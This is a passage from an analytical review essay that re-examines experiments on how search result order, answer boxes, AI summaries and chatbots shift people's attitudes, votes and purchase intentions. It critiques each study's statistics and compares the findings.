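An experiment could separate the effects of exposure, trust in the search engine, and memory or interpretation. One group would read the same ten pages in full, five on each side. The experimenter would independently randomise the reading order and the rank displayed next to each page. An effect of displayed rank would point to trust, and an effect of reading order would point to memory or interpretation. A second group would choose what to open from the same ranked list. If rankings moved this group's opinions more than the first group's, the extra influence would come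 from exposure. Telling some people that the order is random would be another check, because it should remove any trust in the top results but leave the other two influences intact.

### The same ten results in three orders

Draws and colleagues carried out part of this test in a preregistered study of five topics, such as whether zoos should exist and whether obesity is a disease. Most people in a pilot survey had only mild opinions on these topics, and each participant in the study held a mild or neutral view of the topic they were assigned. Everyone with the same topic got the same ten results, five supporting and five opposing, and only the order varied. In the "extreme bias" condition, the top five results all took one side. In the "moderate bias" condition, only the top two did, and the sides were mixed after that. In the "little bias" condition, the sides were mixed throughout.

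The researchers required participants to spend at least two minutes on the page so that they would look down the whole list. This was meant to reduce differences in exposure and leave mainly order effects, but it worked only in part. About 55% of people clicked the first result, and only about 15% clicked each result from the sixth down.

Of the 364 people in the final sample, 70% gave a different answer on the seven-point attitude scale after searching, and the average change was 1.06 points. The average change did not differ reliably between the three orders. In a Bayesian analysis, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, the results were 8.56 times as likely under the hypothesis that order had no influence as under the hypothesis that it did. Draws and colleagues concluded that order effects are unlikely to explain SEME in people with mild views.

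However, this test has a serious problem because the researchers measured how far people moved and ignored the direction. For example, two groups of 100 people might see different orders, and everyone might move by one point. After a mixed order, 50 move toward supporting zoos and 50 move away. After a slanted order, 75 move toward supporting them and 25 move away. The average size of the change is one point in both groups, so the measure shows no effect, even though the slanted order changed the direction in which a quarter of the people moved. The researchers had planned to use the signed change, but dropped it because half of the rankings favoured each side and the shifts might cancel out. They could have kept the shifts from cancelling out by counting movement toward the favoured side as positive.

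They did report the signed changes in an exploratory analysis, which gives a rather different picture.

| Order | Supporting pages as share of clicks, pro / anti ranking | Average attitude change, pro / anti ranking | Gap in attitude change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little bias | 53% / 49% | +0.13 / +0.11 | 0.02 |
| Moderate bias | 66% / 44% | +0.21 / +0.04 | 0.17 |
| Extreme bias | 74% / 32% | +0.50 / −0.17 | 0.67 |

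The gap grows with the bias. In the extreme condition it corresponds to a *d* of about 0.48 between the two slanted pages, or about 0.24 between a slanted page and a balanced one, which is not far below Epstein and Li's results. If the ranking had no effect, a gap this large would arise by chance about 1% of the time. That would not have met the researchers' threshold of 0.6%, which they set to allow for testing nine hypotheses. The study is therefore suggestive evidence that a ranking can shift attitudes even when the page is balanced, and much weaker evidence against a ranking effect than its headline conclusion implies.

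The study's evidence on exposure is more useful. People who opened a larger share of supporting pages tended to move further toward support, with a correlation of 0.34. The share accounts for about 12% of the variation in attitude change. Participants' initial views did not predict which side they opened, so the researchers doubt that people were just looking for confirmation. But participants chose what to click, and someone already persuaded by a headline may have opened more pages on that side. The correlation therefore does not prove that reading the pages changed their minds.

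Draws and colleagues also examined the 77 people who had read exactly as many supporting as opposing pages. In this group, which side the ranking favoured made no detectable difference. We would expect this if the ranking effect came from which pages people read rather than from order itself. But with only 77 people, the comparison could reliably detect only a large difference, of about 0.6 in *d*, and some of the 77 had seen the mixed order, which hardly favoured either side.

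I still think exposure is the more likely explanation, because differences in clicks and attitudes grew together as the rankings became more slanted. Order may also have a small effect of its own.

### People who never open a page

If a ranking works by changing what people read, it should have little influence on people who open none of the results. Ziems, Held and colleagues (2024) provide some evidence on this in *Measuring and Addressing Indexical Bias in Information Retrieval*. They call ranking bias *indexical bias* and developed an automatic score for it, DUO, which is 0 for the most balanced order of a given set of documents and 1 for the most one-sided.

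To test whether the score predicts real influence, they asked American adults how far they agreed with a position, for instance that anarchism is a viable alternative to the state. Participants then saw up to ten results in either the most or the least biased order, chosen at random, summarized their opinion, and rated their agreement again. The results were articles written by GPT-3.5 Turbo in 200 trials and real web pages found through Google in 225.

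Across all the trials, the bias score did not reliably predict how opinions changed. Participants clicked at least one link in only 118 of the 425 trials (99 of the 225 with real pages and 19 of the 200 with synthetic articles). In those 118 trials, the most one-sided order shifted opinion by about 0.37 points on a seven-point scale compared with the most balanced order. If bias had no effect, a relationship this strong would occur about 3% of the time.

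Ziems and colleagues conclude that their score helps to predict SEME when people click through to an article. They also point out that the statistical model explains about half of the variation in final opinions, but most of that comes from people's opinions before the search, which the model includes. Across all the trials with real pages, bias had no detectable effect, yet the model still explained 47% of the variation.

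The finding fits exposure better than trust in the top result, because people who only scan the headlines also see which side comes first. But the researchers identified the clickers after random assignment, and people who click are probably more interested or more willing to learn, which may make them easier to persuade. An experiment that randomly required some people to open pages and prevented others from doing so would test this more directly.

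### Searchers who already have a strong view

In *Explaining Search Result Stances to Opinionated People* (2023), Wu, Draws and colleagues studied 203 people with the strongest possible view, for or against, on atheism, intellectual property rights or school uniforms. About half saw a page whose top four results argued against their view, and the others saw one whose top four results were neutral. The remaining six results were balanced in both cases.

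Attitudes moved by an average of 1.1 to 1.3 points in every condition, and the slanted ranking made no detectable difference. Wu and colleagues again measured the size of the change without its direction, but this does not matter here because everyone started at one end of the seven-point scale and could only move inward. Judging by the published figures, the true difference between the two rankings was probably less than 0.3 points either way. This is reasonably good evidence that a single slanted page has little added effect on people with strong views, at least when they are told in advance that the results might be biased.

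The change of more than a point in both groups does not show that reading the results moderated people's views either. If researchers select people who gave the most extreme answer, some will have answered more extremely than usual and will tend to give a milder answer next time. A group that answered twice without searching would show how much of the change came from this selection.

People with strong views may also leave the search results without opening any. Cau and Tintarev (2024), in *Navigating the Thin Line*, gave 257 opinionated participants 40 results on the same three topics and let them enter as many queries and open as many pages as they liked. When the ranking strongly favoured the opposing side, participants' clicks shifted toward pages that contradicted their views. But 49 participants (19%) opened no results.

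About 65% of those 49 had been assigned to the more biased rankings. Since the groups were roughly equal in size, about 25% of people with the more biased rankings opened nothing, compared with about 13% of the others. Cau and Tintarev suspect a backfire effect, in which people who encounter contrary information reject it and stop searching. A few written comments did mention the bias, but other people may have given up because they already had an opinion and the task gave them little reason to go on. The abandonment shows that rankings are limited in practice because they cannot expose people to pages they decline to open, but it is not evidence that anyone's view hardened.

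### Several searches in a row

Most experiments allow one search on one page of results, but people often rephrase a question and try again. In *Cognitively Biased Users Interacting with Algorithmically Biased Results in Whole-Session Search*, Wang and Liu (2024) had 1,321 people search three times in a row on a topic such as homework or school uniforms. Each participant already favoured one side. Some pages favoured the participant's side, either by ranking it first or by giving it all of the top six results. Others favoured the opposing side, hid strongly worded results that agreed with the participant, or were balanced. The researchers varied how many of the three pages were slanted and when the slanted pages appeared.

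Neither the number of slanted pages nor their position in the session reliably affected attitudes overall. Participants' views became about 0.8 points milder on average, and almost all of the change came after the first search. Wang and Liu suggest that the first page may have supplied most of the new information, or that the change was a demand effect, in which participants answer as they think the researchers expect. People selected for having an opinion also tend to answer more mildly the second time, which could explain part of the change.

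The timing of the slanted pages did appear to matter among people who said they were less open to conflicting opinions. But the researchers found this after dividing the sample in several ways, and some groups they compared had as few as 19 people.

The ranking affected what people read. When the participant's own side came first, 65% of clicks went to pages that agreed with the participant, compared with 48% when the opposing side came first. People who saw the opposing side first also clicked more results and looked further down the page, apparently searching for support. The two groups' opinions did not detectably differ afterward, which is some evidence against the exposure explanation. However, the difference in what they read was only 17 percentage points, much smaller than the 42 points in the extreme condition of Draws and colleagues. Most sessions also included at least one balanced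 page, and the participants already had opinions.

### Newer studies change the content as well

Researchers have mostly moved on from experiments that reorder a fixed list of results. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies, 14 of them preregistered, on what happens when people type queries that reflect what they already believe and the search engine returns narrowly matching results. This combination limited how much people revised their beliefs, on topics ranging from health to finance and with tools including Google and ChatGPT. The searcher's own wording helps produce the one-sided results, even if nobody manipulates the ranking.

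*AI-Supported Information Seeking*, a 2026 preprint, reports an experiment on ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank candidates in order of preference. Participants received search information either for or against the system, and this strongly affected their attitudes. Both projects support the idea that the information people receive influences them, but neither can show whether order has its own effect, because the content changed too.

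The closest recent study to a repeat of the balanced-page experiment is *From SERPs to Sound* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026). The researchers reused the most slanted order from Draws and colleagues, with five results on each side, but added an AI-written overview to the page. Their 483 participants also listened to an AI-generated podcast on the same topic, either before or after seeing the search results. Attitudes changed more when the podcast came first. Wang and colleagues designed the study to compare sequences of media. Even the attitudes people reported right after searching do not isolate the effect of the ranking, because the overview may also have influenced them.

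## What happens when people get one answer instead of a list?

A ranked list seems to influence people mainly through the pages they choose to open, and a single answer removes most of that choice. Suppose the parent's search brings up one headline saying that raw milk may prevent asthma and another linking it to kidney failure. She can see that the pages disagree without opening either. When a system merges the pages into one paragraph, she learns of the disagreement only if the paragraph mentions it. She also has less reason to open the pages, because she already seems to have her answer.

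A single answer can show people views they would have skipped in a list. Given a list, someone looking up raw milk might open only the pages that favour it, whereas a fair summary would also include the warnings. So whether a single answer makes people easier to steer depends on what it includes and on what they would have read otherwise.

There is decent evidence that people open fewer pages when they get an answer directly. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* (Epstein, Lee and colleagues, 2022) cites an analysis of 112 million searches covering *answer boxes*, the short answers that Google placed above its results before AI summaries. When a box appeared, clicks on the first result fell from 26.0% to 19.6%. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a paper on how far people rely on chatbots when searching, summarises an experiment by Kaiser and colleagues in which people had to pick the best of several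 options. Participants with ChatGPT visited fewer outside websites than participants with Google, and did no worse at the task. However, that task had a best answer, and on a disputed question someone who skips the pages cannot tell what the answer left out.

### Answer boxes that endorse a candidate

Epstein and his co-authors ran three experiments with 1,736 American voters recruited through Mechanical Turk. The first two reused the Kadoodle search engine and the Australian election between Gillard and Abbott, and added an answer box above the results.

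These boxes openly endorsed a candidate. One said that "Julia Gillard is the better candidate" and the other that "Tony Abbott is the better candidate". The pro-Abbott box also quoted a web page that called Gillard "clueless about what needs to be done" to improve education. A box that only picked favourable facts might have a much smaller effect.

In the first experiment, 421 people saw search results slanted toward one candidate, and about half of them also saw a box endorsing the same candidate. The VMP was 44.1% without the box and 48.7% with it. If half of the participants preferred the favoured candidate at the start, as Epstein and colleagues assume in their worked example, support rose by about 22 percentage points without the box and 24 with it. If the box had no effect, a gap at least this large would still appear by chance about a third of the time.

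Participants also rated their voting preference on an 11-point scale. People without the box moved 1.96 points toward the favoured candidate, and people with it moved 1.89. The box therefore had no measurable extra effect on preferences when the page was already slanted, although the researchers write in their discussion that it increased the impact of the results. People with the box also opened fewer results, an average of 3.4 compared with 4.3 for people without it.

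The second experiment isolated the effect of the answer box by placing it above results that alternated between the two candidates. Of the 177 participants, 119 saw a box and 58 did not. Among those who saw one, the VMP was 38.6%, the figure the abstract gives for answer boxes. If participants were evenly split at the start, this would be a rise of about 19 percentage points in support for the favored candidate.

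The 11-point scale suggests a smaller effect. The average preference for the favoured candidate rose from 0.08 to 0.97, less than half the movement in the first experiment. Under the bell-curve method used earlier, an average of 0.97 with a standard deviation of 3.90 puts about 60% of people on the favoured side, or 10 percentage points above an even split. The same calculation for the slanted results without a box gives 68%, fairly close to the 72% implied by their VMP. So the two measures roughly match for slanted results but not for the box, and a sample of 119 is too small to settle whether the box's effect is nearer 10 percentage points or 19.

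Participants' opinions of the candidates changed even less. Their overall impression of both candidates worsened after the search, by 1.14 points on a ten-point scale for the endorsed candidate and 1.76 for the rival. Epstein and colleagues report that the difference between these declines was not statistically significant, nor were similar differences for trust and likeability. They think this makes sense because the boxes gave almost no information about the candidates.

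It is unclear why the votes moved. Some participants may have trusted the box's recommendation. Others may have given the answer that the page plainly suggested, which would be a demand effect. It is also unclear how much the box itself contributed, because no group saw the same endorsement elsewhere, such as in an advertisement or the headline of the top result.

### A voice assistant with no results at all

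For the third experiment, the researchers built Dyslexa, a simulated voice assistant modelled on Amazon's Alexa. They switched to the 2019 Australian election between Scott Morrison and Bill Shorten. The 1,138 participants hardly knew either candidate (average familiarity was 1.1 out of ten for each). Participants chose questions from a list of ten and heard a spoken reply to each, with no search results to compare it with.

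The paper reports VMPs but not the underlying counts, which can be calculated from the VMPs and the significance tests. The table shows the three groups in which every answer favoured the same candidate.

| Answers heard | Chose favoured candidate before | After | VMP | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73 of 142 (51%) | 105 (74%) | 43.8% | 22.5 |
| 4 | 79 of 153 (52%) | 126 (82%) | 59.5% | 30.7 |
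| 6 | 76 of 145 (52%) | 126 (87%) | 65.8% | 34.5 |

In the control groups, which heard answers favouring each candidate equally often, the vote changed by at most 7.1%. The first slanted answer accounted for most of the effect, and hearing six answers instead of one added 12 points. In two other groups, the second answer favoured the rival, but the VMP was still 59.2% with four answers and 50.0% with six.

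These effects are large, and bigger than most of those found with rankings, but some of the answers must have been false, not just selective or framed to favor one candidate. In answer to a question about relations with the United States, half of the slanted groups heard that Morrison wanted a stronger relationship while Shorten wanted more trade with Russia and China. The other half heard the same sentences with the names swapped. An American who believes the answer has an obvious reason to prefer whichever man wants closer ties with her country, and she knows nothing else about either of them.

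The experiment shows that people believe an assistant's factual claims about strangers and vote accordingly. A leaflet might well have had the same effect, but the experiment had no leaflet group for comparison. The result is much more relevant to a system that states falsehoods than to one that chooses among accurate facts.

Epstein and colleagues also extrapolate from the answer box results to a US election with 150 million voters. They calculate that more than 2.9 million votes could move if 10% of voters were undecided and all of them relied on boxes favouring one candidate. This estimate assumes that answer boxes would sway Americans as much about their own candidates as about two Australians they had barely heard of. The effect of rankings in the live Indian election was about a fifth as large as in the comparable US experiment. If the effect of answer boxes shrank by as much, the estimate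 would fall to roughly 600,000 votes, still assuming that every undecided voter saw and relied on the boxes.

### AI summaries that stress benefits or harms

The raw-milk experiment by Xu and colleagues used summaries much closer to the ones people see. It also covered water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners and genetically modified foods. For raw milk, the benefit summary described possible protection against asthma and allergies and did not mention infection. The harm summary listed *E. coli*, *Salmonella*, paralysis and kidney failure.

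The balanced search results stayed on the page, so participants could still see that sources disagreed, although they could not open any of the results. The experiment therefore tests whether a one-sided summary influences people who can also see opposing headlines, but not whether the summary stops them from reading further.

The next table compares people who saw each kind of summary with the control group. All three outcomes use six-point scales.

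| Outcome | Benefit summary | Harm summary |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude | 0.38 points (*d* = 0.25) | 0.40 points (*d* = 0.27) |
| Intention to consume | 0.15 points (*d* = 0.09), not significant | 0.35 points (*d* = 0.21) |
| Policy support | 0.06 points (*d* = 0.04), not significant | 0.34 points (*d* = 0.23) |

Attitudes moved about equally far in both directions. Where opinion is evenly divided, an effect of this size would shift about 10 in 100 people from one side to the other. Two people who saw opposite summaries of the same page would differ by an average of 0.77 points, or about half a standard deviation.

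Xu and colleagues write in their abstract that people who saw summaries reported attitudes, intentions and policy support that "aligned more closely with the AI summary stance". This is accurate for attitudes, but only the harm summaries had a detectable effect on intentions and policy support.

The discrepancy comes from the statistical test. Xu and colleagues tested the benefit and harm summaries jointly, checking whether both differences from the control group could be zero. A clear effect of the harm summaries is enough for a significant result on that test, even if the benefit summaries did nothing. Their preregistered plan was to compare each kind of summary with the control group separately. They disclose the change and argue that the joint test fits their hypothesis better and detects effects more easily. But finding out whether a favourable summary makes people more willing to drink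 raw milk requires the separate comparison, which is inconclusive.

The results also don't show that harm summaries are more persuasive than benefit summaries. Xu and colleagues compared the two effects directly and found no significant difference for any outcome. The estimated effect of benefit summaries on intentions is compatible with anything from no effect to one about as large as that of harm summaries.

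Xu and colleagues probably reversed the policy scores before averaging them. The paper describes a scale on which higher numbers mean more support for restrictions, such as limits on the sale of raw milk. On that scale, the averages of 1.84 after harm summaries and 2.18 in the control group would mean that reading about the dangers reduced support for restrictions, but Xu and colleagues treat the result as agreement with the summaries.

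Summaries at the top of the page shifted attitudes slightly more than summaries in the middle, but position made no detectable difference to intentions or policy support. Compared with the control group, benefit summaries raised the average attitude by 0.31 points in the middle and 0.46 at the top. Harm summaries lowered it by 0.26 in the middle and 0.51 at the top. Only the difference between the two harm positions was significant on its own. Xu and colleagues attribute the larger effect at the top to anchoring, people's tendency to rely too heavily on the first thing they see. Attention might also explain some of the gap, since 78% of those with a summary at the top said they had noticed and read it, compared with 73% of those with one in the middle.

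A summary also gives people more to read. Xu and colleagues report no significant difference in reading time across their five groups, but the four groups with a summary averaged 99 seconds on the page and the control group 86. Based on the published figures, chance would produce a difference this large between the pooled summary groups and the control group less than 1% of the time. Reading 100 more words should take about 13 seconds. Some of the effect could therefore come from reading the same side's arguments twice rather than from any special authority of an AI summary.

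### Familiarity and trust in AI

Benefit summaries had more influence on people who knew less about the topic. Each additional point of familiarity, on a six-point scale, reduced the summaries' effect on attitudes by 0.19 points and on intentions by 0.20. Xu and colleagues expected this from older persuasion research. But harm summaries changed attitudes about as much among people who knew the topic well as among those who didn't. As with rankings, it is unclear whether familiarity protects people in general.

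Trust in AI mattered more consistently. Each additional point of trust increased the effect of benefit summaries on attitudes by 0.25 points and on intentions by 0.22. Higher trust also strengthened the effect of harm summaries on intentions and policy support, but not on attitudes.

Some of these patterns may be chance findings, because the researchers ran 24 such tests and followed up some weak results. The patterns for benefit summaries and attitudes are strong enough to take seriously. But participants rated their familiarity and trust after seeing the page, so a convincing summary could have made them feel better informed about raw milk or more willing to trust AI. The researchers also didn't randomly assign trust, and people who trust AI may be easier for any source to persuade.

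### Do people ask chatbots more one-sided questions?

In the experiments so far, the researchers slanted the information. A chatbot user can also slant the answers she gets by asking about the benefits of raw milk but never the risks. This can be a form of *selective exposure*, the tendency to seek out information that supports what one already thinks.

*Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024) tested whether people seek more information that supports their existing views when they search by chat. The researchers asked 115 Americans to research universal health care, student debt relief or funding for sanctuary cities (which limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement), and then write a short essay. One group used an ordinary search engine, another used a chatbot running on GPT-4, and a third used the same chatbot with links to its sources. All three systems drew on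 the same 47 documents, split about evenly between the two sides, and the researchers instructed the chatbot to stay neutral.

Each person had to enter at least three queries. The researchers classified each query as leaning toward the person's existing view, leaning against it or neutral, and subtracted the percentage against from the percentage in favour. The gap was 1.5 percentage points for web search, 15.0 for the chatbot and 16.2 for the chatbot with links to sources. People entered about 3.5 queries each in the chatbot, so a 15-point gap is roughly half a query per person. Adding links made no noticeable difference.

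Sharma and colleagues suggest that people write longer and more opinionated queries in a conversation than in a search box. People may also treat the exchange more like talking to another person, and adapt to what the system has just told them.

But web users can also favor their own side when they choose what to click. In this study they opened an average of 4.48 articles that agreed with them and 3.28 that disagreed, a lean of about 15% toward their own side. The lean in the chatbot users' queries was almost the same, though the two percentages are not strictly comparable, because the one for queries counts neutral queries in the total and the one for clicks leaves out neutral articles. Still, chat may move selective exposure to an earlier step without increasing it much overall. Chatbot users also favored their own side when reading, spending 117 seconds on answers that agreed with them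 and 79 on answers that did not.

The one-sided queries did not lead to a detectable difference in attitudes. On a six-point scale, people's views became more extreme by an average of 0.03 points after web search and 0.08 after the chatbot, and less extreme by 0.08 after the chatbot with links. The essays were equally one-sided in all three groups. Presumably the neutral chatbot still gave people both sides when they asked about only one.

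A difference did appear when participants read two new articles afterwards. On a five-point scale, web search users agreed with the article on their own side 0.8 points more than with the opposing one, while chatbot users agreed with it 1.8 or 1.9 points more. Sharma and colleagues interpret this as a form of polarisation that could distort what people choose to read next. The difference is fairly large and worth testing again with more people. Each group had only about 40 people, so the chatbot users may have been more partisan to begin with. It is also strange that the chatbot would affect how they judged new articles but not their attitudes or essays.

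### Chatbots that take a side

In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues biased the chatbot towards one side of an issue. They removed documents supporting the other side from its database, kept the neutral ones, and instructed it to favour the chosen side. Participants got a chatbot that either agreed or disagreed with their existing view.

| | Agreeing chatbot | Neutral chatbot | Disagreeing chatbot |
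|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 73 | 75 | 75 |
| Lean of queries toward own view | 42.9% | 15.6% | 12.3% |
| Lean of essay toward own view | 51.7% | 34.8% | 15.6% |
| Attitude change toward own view | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.08 |

People asked far more one-sided questions when a chatbot agreed with them. This could create a loop, with each agreeable answer prompting another leading question. Their attitudes also became slightly more extreme, though the difference from the neutral group was just short of statistical significance.

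The disagreeing chatbot made people's essays more balanced but did not change their minds, whereas the health summaries moved attitudes in both directions. Sharma and colleagues made everyone take a side on a well-known political question beforehand, while many people probably have no firm opinion on artificial sweeteners. The essays may also be a poor measure of belief, since people had to write them with whatever material the chatbot provided.

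The comparison with the neutral group is weaker because its 75 members were the chatbot users from the first experiment, and the researchers recruited the other 148 people later. They randomly assigned only those 148 between the agreeing and disagreeing chatbots. These two groups differed clearly in their queries and essays, but not in their attitudes.

### The effect of the question itself

People who choose different queries about a topic also differ in many other ways, so Leung and Urminsky isolated the effect of wording by randomly assigning participants a one-sided query, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad". Some participants entered their query into Google. In a separate study, 774 others read an answer that ChatGPT had given to a one-sided query. The figures below are the differences in belief between people assigned opposite queries on three of the topics.

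| Topic | Google (*d*) | ChatGPT (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Future gas prices | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Future crime rates | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Nuclear energy | 1.39 | 0.50 |

A leading question therefore affected beliefs through either system. ChatGPT had this effect even though its answers acknowledged the opposing view. Its effects were about the same size on these three topics, while Google's varied widely. The table cannot show which system sways people more, because the researchers did not randomly assign people to Google or ChatGPT. The ChatGPT study also used version 3.5, which is now very old.

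Assigned queries probably exaggerate the problem. When Leung and Urminsky let people write their own search terms on six topics, most of the terms were fairly neutral, and between 9% and 34% leaned to one side, depending on the topic.

Designers can also make a chatbot's answers less closely tied to the user's question. In another experiment, 793 people asked a chatbot how age affects mental abilities. Half received an answer written to be as relevant as possible to their question, and half received one written to cover several perspectives. People with the broader answer ended up 0.58 points more positive about ageing on a seven-point scale (a *d* of about 0.4), and found the answer just as useful and relevant. Neither group chose its version or knew that another existed. The finding also shows that an instruction hidden from users can change what they believe, whichever view it favours.

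### A newer comparison of search and chat

*Search or Chat?* (Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary search engine with a chatbot running on GPT-5 mini. The 194 participants each researched one of four familiar debates, such as whether to ban bottled water or whether students should wear uniforms. Before and after their research, they listed the arguments they knew, and at the end they explained their position. The researchers had predicted that chatbot users would learn fewer new arguments and reason less critically.

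The results supported neither prediction. Chatbot users listed 2.8 new arguments on average and search users 2.6. Their reasoning scores were also nearly identical, at 2.82 and 2.85 out of four. About two thirds of each group kept exactly the same attitude. Of the rest, similar shares became more extreme or more moderate, while five chatbot users and three search users switched sides.

Chatbot users spent longer on the task, eight minutes compared with five and a half. This is evidence against the idea that people accept the first answer and move on, though the chatbot users may just have had more text to read.

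Yu and colleagues designed the study to detect a moderate difference, so it could easily have missed a small one. The published margins of error allow for chatbot users learning anywhere from 0.4 fewer new arguments to 0.8 more. Most participants lived in South Africa and had a university degree. The researchers did not score how one-sided the queries were, so the study neither confirms nor contradicts the main finding of Sharma and colleagues. Both tools generally gave comprehensive information, so the study tests the effect of format when the content is good.

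They also cite contrary evidence. In a series of online and laboratory studies with 10,462 participants, Melumad and Yun found that people who learned from language-model summaries developed shallower knowledge than people who used web search. The advice these participants then wrote was less likely to persuade others to follow it. A count of arguments made right after the task could miss that kind of difference.

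## Do AI summaries and rankings change what people choose to buy?

Shopping experiments offer a firmer test than opinion studies, which rely on questionnaire answers, because researchers can calculate how often people would pick a promoted product by chance. If a shop promotes one product in five at random, people who ignore the promotion will still pick a promoted product about 20% of the time, and anything above that is the promotion's effect. Some shopping experiments also record choices that cost people money, such as hotel bookings, although others only ask people what they would buy. Shoppers usually have less reason than voters to resist advice, so effects on purchases may not carry over to attitudes on public issues.

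### Hotels in random order

The best evidence on rankings comes from an experiment that the travel website Expedia ran on its own customers, which Ursu (2016) analysed in *The Power of Rankings*. Some customers saw hotels in Expedia's usual order, with the most relevant first, and others saw them in random order. The data cover 166,036 searches over eight months and include real bookings.

Hotels at the top of Expedia's list sell more rooms partly because of their position and partly because Expedia puts appealing hotels there, so ordinary sales figures cannot separate the two effects. In a randomly ordered list, an appealing hotel is as likely to come last as first, so any advantage the top hotels have must come from their position.

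Hotels near the top of the randomly ordered list got more clicks, but once customers had clicked on a hotel, its position made no difference to whether they booked it. Suppose 1,000 people see a hotel in first place and another 1,000 see it in tenth place. If 100 people in the first group and 40 in the second click on it, and a tenth of those who click book, the hotel gets ten bookings in first place and four in tenth. The higher position more than doubles bookings by drawing more clicks, without making the people who click like the hotel more.

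In Expedia's usual order, by contrast, position also predicted bookings among people who had clicked on a hotel. Ursu attributes this to the better hotels being near the top. A researcher with data only from the usual order would have overestimated the effect of rank.

This fits the exposure explanation of the search experiments. However, Expedia randomised the order of the hotels, not which ones people clicked. People who click on a hotel far down the list may be more thorough than others, or may have seen something they especially liked in the listing, and either could make them more likely to book. That could hide a small effect of rank on how much people like what they find.

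Ursu also tested why people click less on lower-ranked hotels. Expedia sometimes inserted an advertisement for an unnamed hotel at a discount, pushing the hotels below it down one place. People could learn nothing about the quality of those hotels from the advertisement, yet they were less likely to click on them. Ursu concludes that rank matters because looking further down takes effort, rather than because customers assume that lower-ranked hotels are worse. The advertisement may also have drawn some of their attention away.

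The effect is modest in money terms. Ursu's dissertation estimates the average position effect at $2.64, which is roughly the extra cost to the customer of searching one place further down. The journal version, *The Power of Rankings* (2018), lowers the estimate to $1.92. Earlier estimates without random rankings ran as high as $35. Ursu dropped more than half of the 9.9 million original records when cleaning the data, which included rooms listed at over $19 million a night.

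The same influence over clicks can help customers. In a simulation, Ursu reordered the hotels by how much customers were likely to want them. The average customer gained the equivalent of $28.69, about a fifth of the purchase price, and at least 40% of that gain came from searching less.

### How often a summary changes a review's verdict

Unlike a ranking, an AI summary rewrites a product's description. Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) report in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* that people were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a language model's summary of a review than after reading the original. But the researchers tested only summaries that made a review sound more favourable than it was, and such summaries were rare.

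To measure how often summaries change a text's sentiment, the researchers had six models summarise 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics, one review at a time, and 1,000 news interviews. GPT-4o-mini then labelled every original and every summary as positive, neutral or negative. Averaged across reviews and interviews, the two labels differed in 26.42% of cases. UC San Diego's press release, *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, incorrectly gives this figure as the rate for reviews. The individual results give a rate of 22.4% for reviews alone, ranging from 14.5% to 34.5% depending on the model.

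Some of these changes are probably labelling errors. Alessa and colleagues told the paper's peer reviewers that GPT-4o-mini's labels matched customers' star ratings for 92% of the reviews in a test. If it mislabelled 8% of the reviews and, independently, 8% of the summaries, it would report a change in about 15% of pairs where nothing had changed. Three of the six models had rates between 14.5% and 16.0%. The actual number of false changes should be lower, because when GPT-4o-mini mislabels a review, it will often mislabel the summary in the same way. One peer reviewer pointed out that the study did not compare the models with human summarisers, who might shift the tone of a review just as often.

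An example from an earlier version of the paper shows how hard the labelling is. A customer enjoys a tablet's apps but complains about its storage and battery, and decides to return it. The summary mentions all of this. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral and the summary negative, although most readers would probably consider the summary fair.

That earlier version, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues' *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), also reports the direction of the changes for four of the models. The most common change to an Amazon review was from positive to neutral. Only about 4% of summaries turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one, and the buying experiment used only summaries of this kind.

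### Would you buy it?

For that experiment, the researchers recruited 70 people and chose examples in which the change of sentiment was extreme. The products included headsets, headlamps and radios. Participants read either the original reviews, which were neutral or negative, or the positive summaries of them, and said whether they would buy the product, but they did not spend any money.

Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* reports that participants said they would buy the product 83.7% of the time after reading a summary and 52.3% of the time after reading an original review. The difference is 31.4 percentage points, or a relative increase of 60%. (The 60% hallucination rate in the article's headline is a separate result, from questions about news events.) The paper's "32% more likely" is the percentage-point gap between the rounded figures, 84%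 and 52%, so it understates the relative increase.

Under the bell-curve method, this gap corresponds to a *d* of about 0.9, far larger than the *d* of about 0.25 for attitudes in the raw-milk study. The published test statistic implies roughly 700 answers, or about ten per person. The test treats these answers as independent, although answers from the same person tend to be similar. Even with only 70 independent answers, a gap this large would be unlikely to arise by chance.

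The price people were willing to pay rose by only 4.5%. Misleading text can have a larger effect on price without AI. Axios' *Fake online reviews lead shoppers to overpay, new study says* (2022) describes a survey in which fake reviews led people to overpay by about 12%. In a related experiment, participants chose among five identically priced products, and fake written reviews made them 7 percentage points more likely to choose a faulty one. That shift is much smaller than in the San Diego study, perhaps because people could compare the products.

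The San Diego experiment needed a third group that read accurate summaries of the same reviews. Without one, it is unclear how much of the effect came from the change of verdict and how much from the shortening. The reviews averaged around 1,600 words, among the longest in the Amazon data, and a short text may make a product more appealing simply because it leaves out the details of each complaint.

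The result is also weak evidence about summaries in general. If 4% of summaries turn a review positive and each of these raises purchases by 31 percentage points, the average increase across all summaries is just over one point. Summaries that tone down favourable reviews would lower that average. The models were small or old. A shop's summary normally combines many reviews, so one misread review would matter less.

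### When shoppers see the reviews as well

Shoppers can often check a summary against the reviews on the same page. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested how people combine the two. Their 278 US participants considered a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags, all sold on Amazon. For each product, participants first saw the title, a picture and the description. They then saw an AI summary and four customer reviews, one after the other, in a randomly assigned order.

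The summaries were either Amazon's own or versions that the researchers had reversed by hand, keeping the topics and sentence structure the same. For example, the camera's autofocus was described as fast in Amazon's summary and slow in the reversed one. The customer reviews were genuine and had ratings of either four or five stars or one or two. Each participant saw every combination of positive and negative summaries and reviews across the four products.

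After each step, participants rated, on five-point scales, how they felt about the product and how likely they were to buy it for a friend who had asked them to. Wang and colleagues framed the purchase as being for a friend to reduce the influence of participants' own budgets and needs. But this also removed their personal stake in the decision, and nobody bought anything.

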